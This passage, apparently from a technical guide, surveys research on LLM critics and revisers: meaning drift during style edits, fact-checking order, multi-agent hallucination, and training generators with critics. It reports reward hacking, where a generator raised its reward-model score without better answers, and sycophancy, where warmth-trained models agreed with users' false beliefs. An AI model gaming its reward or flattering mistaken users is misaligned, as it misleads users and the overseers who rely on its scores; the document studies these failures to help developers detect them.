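One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps". This made the argument incoherent, because the essay still concluded that America is not ready.

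This study is better evidence that such changes occur than of how often they do. Changes in vocabulary also affect embeddings, and Abdulhai and colleagues don't count the essays whose conclusions changed. The experts' feedback covered claims and evidence as well as wording, which may have encouraged the models to alter content.

Belem and colleagues measured only how often models changed a sentence's certainty when rewriting it. They had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewrite with its original, with neither labeled, and judged whether one sounded more certain. It made each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time.

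| Task | Rewrites that changed the certainty, average of five models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 50.6% | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewrite a scientific finding as news | 64.3% | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 29.7% | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 20.7% | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Simplifying text for a patient is the closest of these tasks to revising a discharge note, and it changed the certainty of about one sentence in five. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary notes, because the researchers chose half of the radiology sentences for containing a hedge or similar marker. When the models rewrote the whole findings section of a report, the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences changed, although the researchers haven't validated that measurement as thoroughly.

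All these rates are approximate, since people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only about 0.25 for the human annotators. However, GPT-5.4-mini matched the annotators' consensus better than the average annotator did.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably preserve certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, against 29.1% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Instructions helped more. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty, the average rate of certainty changes fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The remaining changes weakened claims about as often as they strengthened them. A builder should include these instructions in the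 rubric and still check the result.

Newer models also change content. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked GPT-6-Luna to make research papers more convincing to reviewers while preserving facts, numbers, attribution and the strength of claims. In a pilot, none of 28 whole-paper rewrites passed their checks. Some changed hedges, and others blurred the difference between what the researchers intended to do and what they had done. When the model rewrote one paragraph at a time, 70.5% of the edits passed.

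If each paragraph has a 70.5% chance of passing and failures are independent, a ten-paragraph text has only about a 3% chance of passing as a whole. A lower pass rate on long texts therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails more often per paragraph. This favors revising in short passages and restoring the original wording of any that fail, as Yang and Wang did when they had the same model polish whole papers.

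### Repeated edits and when to stop

Each round of style criticism gives the reviser another chance to damage the text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on long chains of edits to documents from 52 fields. They paired each edit with another that should undo it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference was damage.

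Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content after 20 edits, and the average for all 19 models was about 50%. These figures probably overstate the risk from style revision, because the tasks involved heavy restructuring and the models did better on local edits.

About 80% of the damage came from a few rounds in which a document's score fell by ten points or more, while other rounds were almost perfect. A builder who inspects only the first round could therefore easily conclude that the reviser is safe. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents, scoring 91.4% after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

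Drift can also build up from edits that each look harmless. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model revised arguments over 11 rounds to make their tone more appropriate. Each edit stayed close to the text it replaced, but together the edits changed the argument's meaning. Belem and colleagues found a similar effect when models repeatedly paraphrased radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one pass and 40% after five. The critic should therefore compare every revision with the original draft, because comparing it only with the previous round can miss the accumulated change.

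Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, may not prevent this. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through long chains of models and found that controlling the temperature and restricting the prompt reduced distortion. But Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more when they always picked the most likely word.

Added text is another sign that a revision may have changed the meaning. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), three models revised documents over ten steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but it inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and users rated the results lower. GPT-4o made fewer correct edits but was more conservative and improved the documents more steadily.

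Each further round of revision usually helps less. In Self-Refine, the average score for including the required concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, then to 46.7 and 49.7 after the second and third. Two or three rounds is a sensible limit for most style critics, and one may be enough for a short note. If violations remain after the last round, the critic should report them to a person.

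### Wikipedia's rule on copy-editing

In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, because the resulting text often breaks the site's core content policies. It made exceptions for translation and copy-editing. According to the policy quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), editors may use a model "to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing" and adopt some of the suggestions "after human review", provided the model "does not introduce content of its own".

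The rule includes a warning that models "can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning", so that the cited sources no longer support the text. This is a particular danger in an encyclopedia because the citation stays in place after the edit, and readers will assume it still supports the sentence.

One copy of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has "refinements" where the text quoted by Boing Boing has "basic copyedits". "Basic copyedits" is narrower, since a refinement could include a better argument. Limiting the exception to an editor's own writing also makes the human review more likely to work, because the writer knows what each sentence was supposed to mean.

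### Comparing the claims before and after

A builder can check for meaning drift by running a fact-checking critic with the original draft as the reference:

1. Extract the atomic claims from the draft and from the revision separately, keeping every negation and hedge.
2. Look for each of the draft's claims in the revision, and mark any that are missing as lost.
3. Look for each of the revision's claims in the draft, and mark any that have no basis there as added.
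4. Compare the numbers, names, negations and certainty in each matched pair, and mark any that differ as altered.

The verifier needs to check both that the draft supports the revision and that the revision supports the draft, because a one-way check can miss a lost hedge. Suppose the draft says a patient has possible pneumonia and the revision says the patient has pneumonia. A verifier could reasonably mark the draft's claim as supported by the revision. The reverse check catches the change, since "possible pneumonia" doesn't support "pneumonia".

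A simple program can do some of the checking before any model runs. Yang and Wang used one to confirm that numbers, equations, citations and headings were preserved, then asked GPT-6.1-Sol whether the meaning, scope and strength of the claims had changed. A program that compares text exactly will flag some harmless edits, such as changing 200 g to 0.2 kg.

An overall similarity score is a poor substitute for comparing claims. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes, for example, split each recipe into ingredients, quantities and steps. General similarity measures, including an LLM judge based on GPT-5.4, captured at most 25% of the variation in those programs' scores.

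A test of whether a text still serves a broad purpose can also miss lost details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times. Programs trained on the rephrased notes predicted hospital readmission about as well as before but got worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on finer details.

For the invented discharge note, comparing the draft with the style critic's version gives these results:

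| Claim in the draft | Claim in the revision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The patient should continue apixaban | The patient should keep taking apixaban | Match |
| Each dose is 5 mg | Each dose is 5 mg | Match |
| The patient takes it once daily | The patient takes it once a day | Match |
| The X-ray suggests possible pneumonia | The X-ray showed pneumonia | Altered |
| The X-ray appearances have not changed | None | Lost |
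| None | The X-ray was of the chest | Added |

The altered claim is the serious one, and the reviser should restore the doctor's uncertainty. The lost claim comes from the draft's phrase "remain in keeping with", which implies that an earlier X-ray looked the same. The phrase may just be a habit of medical writing, so someone who knows the case has to decide whether it matters. The added word "chest" is correct according to the hospital record, but a check against the draft alone can't confirm that.

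The check misses the wrong dose because the draft and the revision both list it as once a day. Only a comparison with the hospital record would catch the error.

It can also miss a change in meaning if the extraction step drops a hedge or the link between two claims, and it won't detect reordered claims.

It is uncertain how many altered texts get through a check of this kind. One of the researchers in Yang and Wang's study examined 20 paragraph edits that had passed the study's automatic checks and judged all of them valid. With a sample that small, the true share of invalid edits could be as high as about 14%. The same researcher reviewed 30 items that GPT-6.1-Sol had passed and Claude Opus 5.5 had rejected, and found that 13 were invalid. A second model from a different company can therefore catch some of the errors the first one misses, but errors that both miss will still get through.

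## Acting on a critique: rewriting the answer or training the generator

A developer can have a reviser use critiques to correct each answer before anyone reads it, or train the generator on many critiques so that its later answers contain fewer errors. Rewriting makes every answer slower and more expensive to produce. Training moves the extra time and expense to before deployment, but users then get answers that haven't been checked individually.

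Rewriting works only if the system can both find errors and repair them, and a model can have one of these abilities without the other.

### Detecting, critiquing and correcting

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits the revision of a summary into three subtasks. Language models judge whether each sentence is faithful to the source (detection), describe the error in each flagged sentence and suggest a fix (critiquing), and rewrite the summary (refinement). The experiments used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on summaries of interviews and meetings. People had already marked the unfaithful sentences in these summaries and explained the errors.

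When the researchers told the models which sentences were unfaithful, GPT-4o's critique named the same error as the human annotator in 95% of cases and Claude's did in 98.5%. When a GPT-4o and Claude pair had to find the sentences first, those shares fell to 67% and 68%. Nearly all of the drop came from the errors that the pair never reported, about 30% of the total.

Pairing different models helped a little with detection, but two copies of the same model did no better than one. GPT-4o and Claude could read each other's verdicts and change their own. Together they scored a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful sentences) of 74.3 on interviews and 80.2 on meetings, against 72.7 and 77.7 for Claude alone.

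The table shows how complete systems performed. MiniCheck, the small verifier described earlier, scored how well the source supported each sentence.

| What the system did | Interviews | Meetings | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| Rewrite only (GPT-4o) | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| Critique, then rewrite (GPT-4o) | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Detect, critique and rewrite (GPT-4o) | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
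| Detect, critique and rewrite (MAMM-Refine's mix of models) | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

When GPT-4o rewrote the summaries without a critique, they became less faithful on two of the three datasets, even though it was told to improve them using the source. Adding a critique reversed this. MAMM-Refine's mix uses GPT-4o and Claude for detection, two copies of Claude for critiques and two of GPT-4o for rewriting. It scored highest on all three datasets, but its lead over GPT-4o doing all three steps alone wasn't statistically significant on this measure. A builder with a small budget should therefore separate the steps before paying for more models.

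Wan and colleagues also compared two ways of combining several models' work. In one, each model read the others' rewrites and revised its own. In the other, the models voted for the best of the finished rewrites. With two copies of Claude, voting scored 82.5 and mutual rewriting scored 79.1. With two copies of GPT-4o, the methods were about equal, but voting took less computation.

### Several copies of one model

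Multi-agent systems, in which several models work on the same answer, are a common way to add review. Most end with a model that reads the others' drafts and decides what to keep. Jang and colleagues tested whether this reduces hallucinations, meaning claims that are false or that the references don't support, in clinical answers. They compared a single model with three arrangements:

- **Panel:** A diagnostician, a pharmacist and a fact-checker answer separately. A moderator keeps only conclusions that at least two of them support.
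- **Debate:** Three peers read one another's answers over two rounds and revise their own. Another agent then settles the answer.
- **Hierarchy:** Three agents propose answers, three more write improved versions, and a final agent combines them.

Within each system, every role used the same model with a different prompt. The researchers ran each system with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B on 200 items from each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about a patient's discharge notes, and finding unsupported statements in discharge summaries. An LLM judge checked the atomic claims in each system's written reasoning, because a clinician may act on the reasoning as well as the answer.

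Testing three arrangements with four models on three tasks gives 36 comparisons with a single model. In 12 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in hallucination excluded zero. Hallucination decreased in four of these, all for GPT-5.4-mini, and increased in eight, spread over the other three models. Chance alone would produce about two such results, so there is probably a real effect, although one or two of the 12 may be flukes. The other 24 don't show whether collaboration helped or harmed.

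The choice of model mattered far more than the arrangement. On the exam questions, 15.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's claims were hallucinations when it worked alone, compared with 29.7% of Llama's. No arrangement changed either figure by more than 5.3 percentage points. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven also made little difference.

Collaboration tended to raise task scores, scoring higher than the single model in 23 of the 36 comparisons. But a better answer can come with worse reasoning, which an evaluator who scores only the answers would miss. With the panel, the share of DeepSeek's exam claims refuted by a reference fell from 5.6% to 4.9%, while the share that no reference could settle rose from 14.7% to 17.4%.

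Jang and colleagues also tested how much depends on the final agent by keeping the hierarchy's saved proposals and changing only the model that combined them. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced Llama, the share of refuted claims on the exam questions fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. In the task of finding unsupported statements, the share of claims that contradicted the source fell from 36.3% to 12.5%.

GPT-5.4-mini alone had a refuted-claim rate of 4.2% on the exam questions, so the mixed system was no more accurate than the stronger model in it. In the reverse arrangement, where Llama combined GPT-5.4-mini's proposals, the rate was 3.1%. A strong model can correct a weak model's draft, but a developer who has the strong model could have it write the answer instead.

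### Showing a model its own errors

To test repair separately, Jang and colleagues asked the same model to answer again whenever a single-model answer contained a flagged claim. They listed the flagged claims in the prompt and told the model not to repeat them. For exam questions, they also included the passage that refuted a claim or stated that no support existed. The model didn't see its earlier answer.

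The table shows the change in each kind of error after the second attempt. The last column shows how collaboration changed each model's hallucination rate, averaged over all nine comparisons.

| Model | Refuted claims (exam) | Claims no reference settles (exam) | Claims that contradict the source (other tasks) | Effect of collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −53% | −33% | −22% | −1.1 points |
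| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | −31% | −16% | −27% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | −19% | 0% | −4% | +1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −10% | +8% | +6% | +1.7 points |

Llama's changes in all three types of error were within the margin of error, even though the prompt listed its errors. Qwen's 4% reduction was also within the margin of error.

One reason is that Llama made new errors while revising. Jang and colleagues counted pairs of contradictory claims in its answers about discharge notes. In the answers where the prompt listed such pairs, the count fell from 17 to 6. But 19 new pairs appeared in answers Llama revised because of other errors, so the total rose to 25. A reviser can follow a critique and still make the text worse, so a developer should recheck the whole revision, not only the claims the critic flagged.

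The experiment probably makes all four models look better than they are. Jang and colleagues redid only the answers with flagged claims, and a second attempt at those would often contain fewer errors by chance. They report no control group that retried without feedback. The same judge supplied the flags and scored the new answers. These problems make the stronger models' gains less certain, but they make Llama's lack of improvement more convincing.

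Ranking the four models by how much they benefited from feedback gives the same order as ranking them by how much collaboration helped or harmed them. With only four models, an exact match would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Jang and colleagues present this as an association and don't claim that the ability to repair errors causes collaboration to succeed. The experiment also identified the errors for the models, whereas a collaborating team has to find them.

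None of the systems in the study could search for evidence or use tools, and the results may not hold for other models or clinical tasks. The judge was least reliable on contradictions within an answer. The researchers also didn't measure omissions, so a system could have lowered its hallucination rate by leaving out a diagnosis that the doctor needed to see.

### Which critic should go last

Many systems need to revise for both facts and style, and the order matters. In the invented discharge note, suppose the fact-checking critic goes first, and the reviser corrects apixaban from once to twice daily. The style critic then asks for simpler wording, and the reviser changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". The note passed its fact check before this change, so the patient will read a diagnosis that was never checked. A change in meaning is especially dangerous this late in the process because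 everyone involved has reason to think the facts are settled.

Putting the style critic first solves part of the problem, since the fact-checking critic then reads the simplified note. But a late factual correction can bring back stiff wording, and a critic that checks only the claims still in the note won't notice one that the style revision removed. A safer order uses two fact checks:

1. Check the draft against the reference and correct the errors.
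2. Revise the style.
3. Compare the revision with the corrected draft to find lost, added or altered claims, and check the changed sentences against the reference.
4. If a sentence fails, restore its corrected wording from step 1.

Step 4 avoids another rewrite, which would need another check. It may leave an awkward sentence in the note, but a correct dose matters more.

The evidence for this order is indirect. In tests by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o made some summaries less faithful when it rewrote them without a critique, even though it had the source and was told to use it. A style reviser often has neither the source nor that instruction, so there is little reason to expect it to preserve facts more reliably.

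### When to stop revising

A loop that corrects facts, like a style loop, can stop when the critic finds no more problems or after a set number of rounds. Wan and colleagues had their models discuss each decision until they agreed, for at most ten rounds. Agreement is a convenient stopping signal, but it doesn't guarantee that the decision is correct.

A clean report doesn't prove that the text is correct either. The GPT-4o and Claude pair missed about 30% of the unfaithful sentences, and the same critic would probably miss many of them again on a second run. Once a critic has stopped finding errors, one pass by a different model is likely to be more useful than several more by the same one.

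A loop should also stop if a revision adds as many errors as it removes, as Llama's second attempts did on the discharge notes. The system should therefore save every version and return the one with the fewest serious errors, which may not be the last.

Two critics can also keep a loop running by undoing each other's changes. For example, a style critic could repeatedly remove "possible" as clutter while a fact-checking critic restores it. The developer can prevent this by giving the factual finding priority and barring later style edits to that phrase. If a factual error remains when the loop reaches its limit, the system should delete the claim, mark it as unverified or send the answer to a person. Deleting a claim such as a dose is risky because the patient needs the correct one.

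### Training on corrected answers

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) objected in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* that rewriting every answer makes a live system too slow. They built a fact-checking critic, FENCE, and used it to train the generator instead.

To train FENCE, the researchers started with public datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a claim. Llama3-70B wrote an explanation and its own verdict for each claim, and they kept the explanation only if the verdict matched the human one. They also collected more evidence from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, keeping it only if it led Llama to the human verdict. They then trained the much smaller Llama3-8B on this data. Its balanced accuracy on a collection of ten fact-checking datasets rose from 66.4% to 74.7%, just below GPT-4's 75.3%.

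They then used FENCE to produce training data for a generator:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A language model splits each passage into claims, and search tools fetch evidence for each one.
3. FENCE gives each claim a verdict and an explanation.
4. For each claim that fails, the researchers ask the generator, without any evidence, whether the claim is factual. If it answers "unknown", the generator deletes the claim. Otherwise it corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation.
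5. The generator continues from the corrected passage, so that an early error doesn't lead to others.
6. FENCE scores all the original and revised answers by the share of their claims that are factual.
7. The generator trains on the best answers, then on pairs of better and worse ones. This second stage, called direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

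Step 4 deals with a problem specific to training. Earlier research suggests that teaching a model to state facts it barely knows can encourage it to state other things it doesn't know. A correction that improves a single answer can therefore be bad training data.

In a test on 100 biographies, Llama3-8B's share of correct facts rose from 51.0% to 65.4% after training. The average number of correct facts per biography rose from 17.8 to 20.4, and the average number of errors fell from 17.2 to 10.8. The trained model wrote less about obscure people and more often refused to write about them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, its share of truthful and informative answers rose from 58.9% to 67.1%.

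Most of this gain remained when the researchers corrected every error instead of deleting obscure claims, with the share of correct facts still reaching 64.4%. When they used FENCE only to rank unedited answers, the share reached 60.9%. More rounds of revision kept improving the training answers, but the generator's test results levelled off after the third round, so the quality of the training data alone isn't enough to judge the process.

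The biography test used the same search tools as the training, which may have favored the trained model. About a third of that model's claims were still wrong, so a critic would need to check its output wherever errors matter.

### Training against an opponent

FENCE checks every claim in every training answer. *RLAC* (2025) describes a cheaper method, reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, in which the critic picks out only the claims most likely to be wrong:

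1. The generator writes ten biographies of a person.
2. For each biography, the critic proposes four facts that it predicts are false.
3. A validator based on FActScore confirms that each fact appears in the biography and checks it against Wikipedia.
4. If the fact is false, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator earns 0. If it is correct, the rewards are reversed.
5. DPO updates both models, and the process repeats.

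The critic therefore has to find new kinds of error as the generator learns to avoid the old ones. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 50 eight-sentence biographies. ArmoRM is a fixed reward model that gives each answer a single quality score without looking anything up. FactTune-FS is an older method that checks every fact.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision | Verification calls |
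|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needed less than a fifth of FactTune-FS's verification calls and made slightly fewer errors, though it also stated slightly fewer correct facts. With only 50 test subjects, the small difference in precision matters less than the reduction in calls. The call count excludes the compute used to train and run the critic, so the overall saving is smaller than the drop in calls.

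ArmoRM did much worse. With four-sentence biographies, training on its scores lowered precision from 0.696 to 0.654. As training continued, the generator moved further from its original behaviour without a matching gain in accuracy. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which the generator learns to raise its score without improving the answer. But ArmoRM also had no access to Wikipedia, so this comparison doesn't show whether RLAC did better because its critic kept learning or because it could check facts.

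One test kept the Wikipedia check but stopped the critic from learning. With Qwen3-4B, factual precision was 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with the learning critic. The generator reached this partly by writing less, and it produced 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. The Wikipedia check therefore seems to explain most of the gain in precision, while the learning critic kept the generator from becoming too brief.

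The frozen critic also got worse at finding errors. By the later rounds, about 81% of the facts it challenged were correct, compared with about 60% for the learning critic. Since about 18% of the facts in both generators' test biographies were wrong, the frozen critic was probably doing little better than choosing facts at random.

In another test, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and precision fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. A developer should therefore test the verifier before training on its verdicts, because unreliable verdicts can make the generator less accurate than it was before.

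### Training for a warmer style

A developer can also train a generator on a style reviser's output. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found that this can make a model less accurate even when the reviser is told to preserve the facts.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound like a close, supportive friend. The prompt, printed in an earlier version of the study, told GPT-4o to keep all factual details unchanged. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals by hand, then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

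The warmer models had higher error rates on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the study's abstract. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it.

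Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. Their error rates rose by as much as 3 points or fell by as much as 13, depending on the model and the test conditions. This suggests that the harm comes from warmth rather than from style changes in general, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a critic that shortens sentences or removes jargon.

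*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), a reply published in October, argues that the experiment needed a neutral control. It proposes training a model on the same conversations without any particular tone, to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the conversations. The cold versions answer part of this objection, because the researchers made them by removing the warmth from the warm replies, so any factual errors that GPT-4o had introduced would probably have remained in both. But coldness is also a style, and it may have made some models more willing to contradict a user. A neutral control would show how much of the gap between warm and cold models comes from warmth and how much from coldness.

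Another follow-up, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), reports a training method that made models safer and their replies warmer. This suggests that developers can avoid some of the harm. However, the models were safer in that they complied with fewer unsafe requests, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell modestly in every model.

Developers who train on a style critic's preferences should therefore measure accuracy before and after training, and include questions in which the user is upset or mistaken. They shouldn't rely on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, because models that made more errors on open-ended questions scored almost as well on these tests as before. Ibrahim and colleagues don't establish which features of a task cause the difference.

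## Testing whether a critic finds genuine errors

A reviser or a training run will follow a critic's mistakes as readily as its correct findings, so a developer should test the critic before relying on it. The test has six steps:

1. Collect three sets of outputs: some with planted errors, some with errors that the generator made itself, and some that careful readers believe are clean.
2. Write down what counts as finding an error before running the critic.
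3. Run the critic on outputs that nobody used to write or tune its prompt.
4. Score every flag as a genuine error, a nitpick or an invented fault, without knowing which critic produced it.
5. Weight the errors by severity.
6. Report the results with intervals that show how much they could vary by chance.

### Planted, natural and clean outputs

| Set | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
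| Planted errors | Recall on a complete list of inserted mistakes | Whether the critic finds the mistakes that the generator really makes |
| Natural errors | Recall on real mistakes that people noticed | Recall on mistakes that everyone missed |
| Clean outputs | The false-alarm rate | Whether the critic finds anything, since one that never flags gets a perfect score |

A tester could plant errors in a discharge note by changing "twice daily" to "once daily", deleting "possible", or, to test for omissions, removing the line about a follow-up scan. Such errors are easy to score, but they may not resemble the ones the generator makes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared bugs that contractors had planted in ChatGPT's code with bugs that ChatGPT had produced and an earlier reviewer had noticed. The planted bugs were more severe and harder to find.

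The natural bugs were easier partly because the researchers collected only bugs that somebody had already caught, which left out the ones that are hardest to notice. A tester can reduce this bias by having several experts read a sample in full, then adding any genuine error that a critic finds.

A set of outputs labeled error-free usually includes some with errors. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer alongside the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of these cases. Second reviewers who read "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

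These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic selected the answers behind the 24% and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers. Still, a tester who counted every flag on these answers as a false alarm would have been wrong about many of them. As with errors in benchmark labels, testers can avoid this by rereading the flagged passages before scoring the flags.

### Deciding what counts as a match

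Suppose the planted error in the discharge note is "once daily", and a fact-checking critic returns five comments.

| Comment | Score |
|---|---|
| "The record gives apixaban twice daily, not once." | Genuine error, and it matches the planted one |
| "Check the apixaban dose." | No match, because it doesn't name a fault |
| "Each dose should be 2.5 mg." | Invented fault |
| "The record has no earlier X-ray, so 'remain' is wrong." | Genuine error that nobody planted, if the record bears it out |
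| "'Dosage' should be 'dose'." | Nitpick |

Without a written rule, a tester who wants the critic to succeed could easily accept "Check the apixaban dose" as a hit. The comment about the X-ray counts towards precision but not towards recall on planted errors. If two comments report the same error, the tester should count the error once.

The rule matters because detecting an error is much easier than locating it. In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on clinical notes and scored detection, location and correction separately. One model, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, correctly judged whether a note contained an error 69.6% of the time, but its accuracy at locating the faulty sentence was only 31.8%.

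Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, distinguished valid critiques of mathematical answers from mistaken ones, from correct complaints about very minor issues, and from critiques that named the wrong problem in a faulty answer. They rejected critiques that named the wrong problem but accepted those that mixed valid and invalid claims. This makes sense for deciding whether an answer is wrong, but a test of the critic itself should score each comment separately. Otherwise, a critic could pass by finding one genuine error, however many others it invented.

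### Weighting errors by severity

A critic can have high recall and still miss the errors that matter most. A severity weight corrects for this:

weighted recall = total weight of the errors found / total weight of all errors

In this invented example, a severe error could injure a patient and a minor one would only confuse them.

| | Severe (weight 10) | Moderate (weight 3) | Minor (weight 1) | Recall | Weighted recall |
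|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | 10 | 30 | 60 | | |
| Critic A finds | 2 | 20 | 58 | 80% | 55% |
| Critic B finds | 9 | 24 | 27 | 60% | 76% |

The weights are a judgement, so someone who understands the consequences should set them before the test. A tester should also report recall at each level, because other weights could reverse the ranking of the two critics.

Ma and colleagues propose a related score for corrections that gives extra weight to key medical terms:

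- K = key terms that the correction shares with the reference sentence / key terms in the reference sentence
- M = the average of three standard measures of similarity between the two sentences
- Score = α × K + (1 − α) × M, where the evaluator chooses α between 0 and 1

In one example, the reference attributes a patient's symptoms to *Schistosoma mansoni*, a parasitic worm, and the model's version attributes them to hepatitis A. M is high because the sentences are otherwise almost identical, but K is low because the crucial term is missing.

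Key terms are only a rough guide to harm. A sentence that wrongly states that the symptoms are *not* due to *Schistosoma mansoni* still contains the right term. If "apixaban" is the only key term in a discharge note, K is the same whether the note says to take it once or twice a day.

### Reporting intervals

If a critic finds 80 of 100 errors, a standard 95% interval for its recall runs from about 71% to 87%. If it finds 16 of 20, its recall is also 80%, but the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. A small test is therefore enough to identify a very bad critic but not to rank two fairly good ones.

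These intervals assume that the errors are independent, but errors in the same letter usually aren't, since a critic that misreads the record may miss them all. A tester can allow for this by drawing whole documents at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculating recall. After repeating this a thousand or more times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Marro and colleagues resample whole questions for the same reason, keeping all the answers to a question together.

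### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT is a useful worked example, although its models are long out of date. It was a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of ChatGPT's code. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and built CriticGPT to help the raters notice mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues hired contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors planted bugs in four steps:

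1. They took a real question and ChatGPT's answer, and edited the code to insert a subtle bug.
2. They described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They ran a critic on the code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly.
4. They compared several critiques of the altered code.

In one example, an edit changes a function that creates several separate lists so that it instead creates several references to a single list. A change made through one reference then appears in all of them, but the code still runs and looks reasonable.

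For the evaluation, contractors saw four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They answered each of these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one invented problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it compared with the others?

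The design's best feature is that it keeps the questions separate. One critique might describe a serious bug and also one that doesn't exist, while another contains only two correct but minor complaints. A single quality score would not show that difference.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their limited knowledge of, for example, some Python libraries. They note that other people might well have outperformed the models.

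The study's most quoted result, 63%, is a preference rate on the naturally occurring bugs. It doesn't mean that CriticGPT found 63% of them. The study's abstract gives the figure for CriticGPT against human critiques, whereas OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the public announcement, gives it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. Both are correct, because the two results happen to be almost identical:

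| Comparison | Preference for the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |

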